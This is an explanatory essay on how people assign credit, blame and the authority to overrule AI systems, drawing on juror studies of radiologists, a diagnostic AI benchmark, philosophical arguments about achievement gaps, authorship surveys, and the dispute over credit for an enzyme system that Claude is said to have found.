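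The buyers may have been the ones who lost standing. Managers could sometimes use the sorters' explanations to reject a complaint, blame the buyer for storing the seed badly and refuse a refund. They were probably right in some cases, but a buyer with a genuine complaint would now have to dispute both the machine's results and the sorters' explanations.

The recruiters started from a weaker position, since senior managers had never had a high opinion of their judgement. They welcomed the AI and showed managers its personality scores as objective evidence. The managers were impressed at first, but then asked questions such as whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters worked with developers on a new report that compared candidates with existing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers used it, and recruiters felt they had more influence. Mayer and colleagues suspect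 this influence may not last, because the report makes the recruiters' contribution look like the AI's, but their fieldwork ended before they could find out.

These workplaces differed in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that better explanations caused the sorters to gain authority. The fieldwork also didn't separate good decisions from bad ones. But it does show that standing doesn't depend only on credit for success. An expert can also gain it by helping clients use a decision that someone else made.

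### The price of disagreeing

Experts who can overrule an AI may be afraid to do so. The evidence comes from experiments in which mock jurors read about a patient who has already been harmed, so it concerns blame, and credit may work differently. Tobia and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2021 about doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. More recent studies have focused on radiologists.

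According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants read nothing about AI, and others learned whether an AI had found the problem.

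2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that when the radiologist and the AI both missed the problem, participants were about as likely to side with the radiologist as when there was no AI. When the AI found the problem but the radiologist missed it, they were more likely to side with the patient.

A second study by the same research team tested whether the order of work matters. In its scenario, a radiologist misses a brain bleed that an AI has flagged, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug that worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the AI reads the scan first and the radiologist looks at it once. In another, the radiologist looks at the scan before and after seeing the AI's result.

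AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the share of the 282 participants who sided with the patient:

| Version | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI first, radiologist reads once | 74.7% |
| Radiologist reads before and after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% |

Reading the scan twice removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion every time. Jurors may have taken the second look as a sign of care. The survey of clinicians described earlier suggests that deciding before consulting the AI also protects a doctor's reputation for skill.

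A rough calculation shows how this penalty could affect a doctor's decisions. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, either mistake would do equal harm, and any harm leads to a lawsuit. The doctor's chance of losing is about 75 per cent after overruling a correct AI on a single reading, and about 56 per cent after following a mistaken one, the same as without AI. A doctor who cared only about the patient would overrule the AI whenever it was less than 50 per cent likely to be right, but for one who cared only about losing in court, the threshold would be 43 per cent, because 0.43 × 75 roughly equals 0.57 × 56. Between 43 and 50 per cent, fear of a lawsuit would lead the doctor to follow advice that was probably wrong. This gap disappears if the doctor does two readings.

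An AI's reputation can make this worse. In the first study, participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the same result. Jurors who know only that an AI found the problem may assume that it is nearly always right, so rejecting its advice looks reckless. If success gives an AI that reputation, doctors could lose some of their freedom to overrule it even if the rules stay the same.

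But the radiologist was always wrong in these experiments, so they can't show how much credit a radiologist would get for overruling a mistaken AI and saving the patient. Such a case would never reach a jury, and the patient might never know that the AI was wrong. Doctors may therefore hear much more about the times overruling an AI went badly than about the times it went well.

### Justified deference and lost oversight

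A doctor who overrules an AI less often may be giving patients the best available care if the AI is usually better. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system works step by step, choosing what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revising its diagnosis as the results come in.

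EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47.

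With a gap this large, a general physician working alone on such a case should usually trust the AI's diagnosis over their own. The study compared the AI only with individual physicians, so it doesn't show that a specialist team should do the same. The cases were also simulated, so the results don't show whether patients would have recovered more often.

Even so large a gap doesn't settle who should catch a particular mistake. The AI got about 52 of the 304 difficult cases wrong, while a physician who was right in 36 per cent of the 304 would have solved about 109. With the same average scores, those 109 could include all 52 cases that the AI got wrong, or none of them. If they included all 52, a pair that always recognised the better answer would solve every case. If they included none, overruling the AI could never correct a mistake and could introduce one.

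The bank's ten loans are a real example of two sources being equally accurate but making different mistakes. The AI's recommendations were right for seven loans, and those from the bankers working with it were also right for seven. But the two sets of recommendations differed on two loans, so each must have been right about one loan that the other got wrong. A customer who knew only that both sources were 70 per cent accurate couldn't tell which to trust on either of those two loans.

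To know when to overrule an AI, we need to know how often the human expert is right when they disagree, and in what kinds of cases. In the example of 100 patients, the doctor and the AI disagree 22 times, and the AI is right in 16 of those cases. If that were all the doctor knew, it would be best to defer to the AI every time, which would give 90 correct diagnoses.

But suppose 7 of the disagreements depend on a physical examination, and the doctor is right in 5 of those but only 1 of the other 15. A doctor who overruled the AI only when the examination mattered would get 93 diagnoses right: the 74 on which both agree, 5 from the examinations and 14 from following the AI in the rest. The AI is more accurate overall, but the doctor should have the authority to overrule it after an examination.

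Deferring to an AI is justified when someone has good reason to think that it is more likely to be right in this kind of case, and would still notice and act on signs that this case is an exception. Oversight is lost when they can no longer recognise an exception, or when they can but nobody listens. A doctor who follows the AI in 99 cases out of 100 could be in either position. We can't tell which from how often the doctor agrees with the AI, but we might be able to if we gave the doctor a few cases in which the AI is wrong.

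Some exceptions can be spotted without diagnostic skill. A nurse may realise that the blood sample came from another patient, or a patient may remember a recent trip abroad that isn't in the record. An AI's high score on cases with accurate records is weak evidence of how it will do when the record is wrong. This is a good reason to let many people question an AI's advice, even if few may overrule it.

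The power to overrule needs more care, because people can claim too many exceptions, as Douer and Meyer's less accurate students did. Doctors who overrate their own part in past successes might do the same. A hospital could check for this by recording who prevailed in each disagreement and who was right. That record would be a better guide to who should overrule whom than how many past successes each party was credited with.

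## Does a person deserve praise for a success that AI made easy?

The experiments described so far measured how much credit people give, but philosophers also ask how much they should give. A hospital could record who was right in every disagreement between its doctors and its AI and still not know whether a doctor deserves praise for a patient's recovery. Some philosophers think a doctor who gets the right diagnosis from an AI deserves rather little credit.

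### When a success isn't an achievement

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that he could no longer be at the top, even as the best human player. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, writing in 2021, saw his despair as part of a wider problem. They argued that automation creates "achievement gaps", where work produces good results that people can't claim as their own achievements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

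1. How far a success is someone's achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed other than by luck, how much effort, time and stress it cost them, and whether they acted voluntarily.
2. When AI takes over the skilled part of a job, the people who remain contribute less to the result and spend less effort on it. Their remaining tasks are often less valuable too.
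3. Other tasks at work don't usually make up for this loss.
4. So automation leaves people with fewer or smaller achievements at work.

All four conditions are matters of degree. A lottery winner causes their own wealth by buying a ticket, but winning depends almost entirely on luck, so the wealth isn't much of an achievement. Effort includes preparation. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but only because of years of training.

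The doctor in the imaginary case meets these standards fairly well. The recovery is valuable, and nobody forced the doctor to consult the AI. The doctor contributed less than someone who thought of the disease unaided, but the success wasn't luck, because the doctor consulted the AI in case the first guess was wrong. The consultation took only minutes, but rereading the blood results drew on years of training. The recovery is therefore partly the doctor's achievement. The argument against praise is much more convincing for a doctor who simply accepted the AI's ranking.

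Danaher and Nyholm distinguish between people who direct machines, people who maintain them and people who follow their orders. They think those who direct machines usually keep the most valuable part of the work. The two doctors have the same job and the same software, but only one is following the software's orders. An achievement gap can therefore depend on how someone uses an AI as well as on what the AI can do.

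The third premise is the weakest. Scripter's reply, *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which automation may create the appearance of achievement gaps, from a strong version, on which people lose possibilities for achievement on balance. A doctor who no longer has to think of rare diseases might spend the time persuading frightened patients to accept treatment, which can be an achievement too. Defending the strong version requires showing that such gains are smaller than the losses. Another reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but argues that the idea of a "gap" is ambiguous and much less worrying than the general threat.

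### Easy to blame, hard to praise

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, made a related argument about people who use language models. Danaher and Nyholm were among the authors. The argument compares what it takes to deserve blame with what it takes to deserve credit:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome just by being reckless or negligent.
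2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person has to make an effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.
3. People can produce good text with a language model while doing very little of this.
4. If they use a model's text carelessly and it harms someone, they can still be reckless or negligent.
5. So people who use language models can be fully to blame for bad results while deserving little credit for good ones.

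This asymmetry concerns what the human user deserves, so it doesn't conflict with the driving study, in which observers gave the AI itself more credit than blame.

The first two premises would be just as true without AI. Someone who leaves a tap running and floods a neighbour's flat deserves blame, but nobody deserves much praise for turning off a tap. AI makes this asymmetry between blame and praise more important because it lets people produce valuable work with very little effort.

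But the argument is weaker when checking the AI's work takes skill, because a user who does it well has shown talent and deserves some credit. When checking is easy, a user who skips it is negligent, but one who does it deserves almost no credit, like a parent who fastens a child's seat belt. The asymmetry between blame and credit is strongest for people who do no checking, or whose checking requires no skill. Rereading the blood results took skill, so the doctor deserves some credit for doing it and would have deserved blame for skipping it.

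Doing one's duty can deserve praise when it is difficult. People praise pilots for landing safely in storms, for example, even though that is their duty. A doctor might likewise deserve credit for rereading blood results if doing so was a difficult part of the job. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, however, the doctor would get little or no credit for doing a duty, because the rule compares a praiseworthy act with what one would ordinarily expect.

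### Praise for checking, choosing and working with others

Defenders of AI users can point to the skill of directing and checking an AI. In the imaginary case, directing the AI took little skill because the doctor only had to enter the symptoms and results. Checking took more, but agreeing with a correct answer doesn't prove that the doctor checked it properly. The doctor deserves praise for checking only if they would probably have noticed a bad answer. If AI systems become so good that few doctors can spot their remaining mistakes, fewer doctors will deserve this praise.

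The doctor can also claim credit for choosing to consult the AI. Danaher and Nyholm themselves accept that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement. But this credit is for judging well whom to ask, just as someone who calls an excellent plumber has chosen well but hasn't fixed the pipe. The doctor deserves less of it once consulting the AI is routine. The doctor's willingness to give up a first guess may deserve more lasting praise, because people stay just as attached to their own ideas when using AI becomes routine.

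Perhaps some of the missing credit belongs to the AI's developers. Danaher and Nyholm deny that AlphaGo's designers were responsible in any meaningful sense for its successful moves, which surprised even the designers. Similarly, the developers of the diagnostic AI don't know this patient and may never have heard of the disease. They deserve praise for building a system that is usually right, much as a teacher deserves some praise for a student's later success. Unlike Shapley values, praise doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so praising the developers is no reason to praise the doctor less, though it's no reason to praise the doctor more either.

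The most general objection is that praise has never required people to do everything themselves. We praise surgeons even though anaesthetists keep their patients alive and other people invented their instruments. Danaher and Nyholm consider a similar idea, that workers could see themselves as part of a successful team, but worry that this would be unconvincing to anyone with a marginal role.

The objection does show that getting help doesn't cancel praise, but the kind of help matters. A surgeon using a scalpel still decides where to cut. Here the AI supplied the correct diagnosis, and coming up with that is the main thing people admire in a great diagnostician. The doctor deserves praise for doubting the first guess, recognising a better answer and taking responsibility for the treatment, but not for thinking of the disease. The same would be true if a colleague had suggested it.

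### Robin's blog post

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people agree with the asymmetry argument. Their 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore each read a story about Robin, who quickly skims a blog post and publishes it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet. In others, Robin got it from a standard language model or from a "personalised" one further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation.

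Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. For the useful post, the differences in credit were:

| | Standard AI compared with no AI | Personalised AI compared with no AI | Personalised AI compared with standard AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +14.3 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +17.6 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | +5.1 |
| Singapore | no data | no data | +17.6 |

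In all three countries with usable data for this comparison, Robin got significantly less credit for using a standard model than for using no AI. Earp and colleagues had to discard Singapore's no-AI results because a programming error had shown those participants information about language models. Personalising the model significantly increased Robin's credit in every country except China.

None of the differences between personalised AI and no AI was statistically significant, and Earp and colleagues concluded that Robin got about as much credit either way. That may slightly overstate Robin's credit with personalised AI, which was lower in all three countries. A rough calculation combining the countries gives a drop of about 6 points, give or take 4. Personalisation seems to have restored roughly three quarters of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States, and less than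 half in China.

It isn't clear why the Chinese results were different. The samples differed in more than nationality. Earp and colleagues used different recruitment platforms, and they excluded 23 per cent of British recruits and 6 per cent of Chinese recruits for failing a comprehension check. Differences in experience with AI, worry about it and interest in new technology didn't explain the result.

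AI use didn't reduce blame for the harmful post. In the United States and China, using AI made no significant difference to how much participants blamed Robin. British participants blamed Robin more with AI than without it, by 11 points for a standard model and 13 for a personalised one. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more when the model was personalised than when it was standard, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for their experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

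People seem to give someone less credit, but not less blame, when that person uses a standard model. The overall gap between credit and blame is not evidence that AI caused it, because participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI. Earp and colleagues also caution that ratings of credit and blame may not be directly comparable.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much credit people would give a careful user. Robin writes a few short prompts and barely reads the result, like the doctor who accepts the AI's ranking without question. A version in which Robin finds and corrects the model's mistakes would better test whether people praise a user for checking the AI's work.

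Some participants explained that a personalised model's output drew on Robin's past work. This fits Danaher and Nyholm's view that what a person puts into an achievement can include earlier preparation. Patients might similarly give a doctor more credit for using an AI trained on the doctor's own cases. But such an AI could also learn the doctor's tendency to suspect common infections, which would have made it less useful to the patient with the rare disease.

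### Which contributions earn a byline?

People make similar judgements when they decide whose name goes on a document. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at IBM, nearly a third of whom developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. Participants imagined writing a document at work with either an AI or a colleague, then rated how they would share authorship for different kinds of help from that partner. The survey didn't say whether the document was a success.

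In this table, −3 means that the participant is the sole author, 0 means equal authorship, and 3 means that the partner is the sole author:

| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Gives recommendations when asked | −1.64 | −1.54 |
| Gives recommendations unasked | −1.37 | −1.61 |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
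| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text unasked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

Both human and AI partners got more credit for contributing content than for improving its form. The AI usually got less credit than a human colleague for the same contribution, and the difference was significant for 11 of the 17 kinds of help. But it didn't get significantly less for new ideas or recommendations, the contributions most like those of a diagnostic AI. People may therefore reduce an AI's credit less for advice than for writing, though a survey of this size could have missed a modest difference.

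An AI that wrote a complete text unasked got significantly more credit than one that did so on request. Being asked made no significant difference to how much credit a colleague got. Participants seem to have treated a request to an AI as part of the human's contribution. One said that the AI wouldn't have written the article "without my drive in the process". This supports the idea that directing an AI earns some credit, at least when the AI does the writing. Asking for recommendations didn't significantly affect how much credit either an AI or a colleague got.

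Participants gave several reasons for crediting AI less. Some mentioned the effort people put into writing, which bears on what they deserve. Others said that a person has to take responsibility for publishing the text, or that readers need someone to contact. The last two are reasons to put a human's name on a document even if that person did little to earn praise for it. Ye notes that whether AI help should reduce someone's professional credit also depends on the norms of the setting.

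People sometimes claim more credit than they think they have earned. A paper by He and colleagues describes earlier research by Draxler and colleagues on an "AI ghostwriter effect". People didn't consider themselves authors when an AI had written the text, but they were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's.

### 950 agents and four years of work

A recent dispute in biology shows how hard these ideas can be to apply to a real success. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Repeated stretches of DNA near the enzyme's gene resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude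 discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic's other descriptions give people a somewhat larger role. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares several of them. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in "the initial prompt and the lab work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, the initial search ran without human intervention, but in a later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

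Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, though earlier studies had identified the system's central enzyme.

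*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

If Anthropic's account is right, its scientists have a fairly clear achievement gap for the search. They chose the problem and wrote the prompt, but the agents found the pattern. The scientists' achievements would be designing the project, directing the later analysis and doing the experiments. If Mestre is right about human guidance, the scientists deserve more praise for the search than Anthropic gave them. That would reverse the ghostwriter effect, since a company that sells an AI has a commercial reason to emphasise the AI's help, while a writer may want to hide it.

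It is also unclear how big the achievement is, because value is one of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions and the enzyme system's function is still unknown. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports one biologist's argument that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. If so, most of the praise would go to whoever works out what this system does.

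News reports divided the credit differently. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) presented Claude as a helper in its headline. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) credited the AI with the discovery in its headline, then opened by saying that Anthropic's biologists had used AI to identify the genes. The art experiments by Epstein and colleagues suggest that such descriptions could lead readers to quite different views of who deserves the credit.

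A fast AI search wouldn't diminish the Copenhagen team's achievement. If Mestre's account is right, the team made the finding through years of skilled effort, and a later 21-hour search doesn't change that. Lee Sedol's 18 world titles are still achievements for the same reason. But AI can make it harder to get recognition for such work, because a rival can now reach the same result before the team has published.

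### Who can be an author or an inventor?

The headline of Anthropic's announcement credits Claude, but the technical report lists six authors, all affiliated with Anthropic. Scientific journals generally expect human authors. In 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute to the research, help draft the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for all of it. They thought a language model could arguably meet the first two criteria, but not the accountability requirement.

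When He and colleagues reviewed the rules in early 2025, many journals and publishers required authors to acknowledge AI use but did not accept AI as an author. The IBM workers, however, thought an AI that added new ideas deserved secondary authorship, and one that turned notes into a coherent text deserved about an equal share.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed acknowledging an AI that meets only some of the criteria, just as one would a person. They followed a similar rule, disclosing that they had used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document before writing their own manuscript. They wouldn't require disclosure for using AI to think of a title or shorten a few sentences.

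An AI can't be an author because it can't be held accountable, but being accountable isn't enough to make a person an author. Someone who wrote a single prompt and then approved the finished paper might not have contributed enough to the research or the writing to qualify. If nobody contributed enough, the paper could be a scientific success even though no one qualified as its author.

Patent law can produce a similar gap. In the United States, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in Thaler v. Vidal that an inventor must be human. Suppose an AI later thinks of a medical use for the enzyme system. The AI can't be the inventor, and a scientist who only asked it to look for uses may not qualify either. Publicly crediting the AI with the idea might weaken the company's claim that a human invented it.

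Countries' copyright laws differ in how they treat people who direct an AI. US copyright protects only the human parts of a work made with AI, according to He and colleagues. In the United Kingdom, the owner of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" to create it. Someone who sets up an AI and lets it do the rest could therefore own the result in the United Kingdom but not in the United States, although they deserve the same praise in both.
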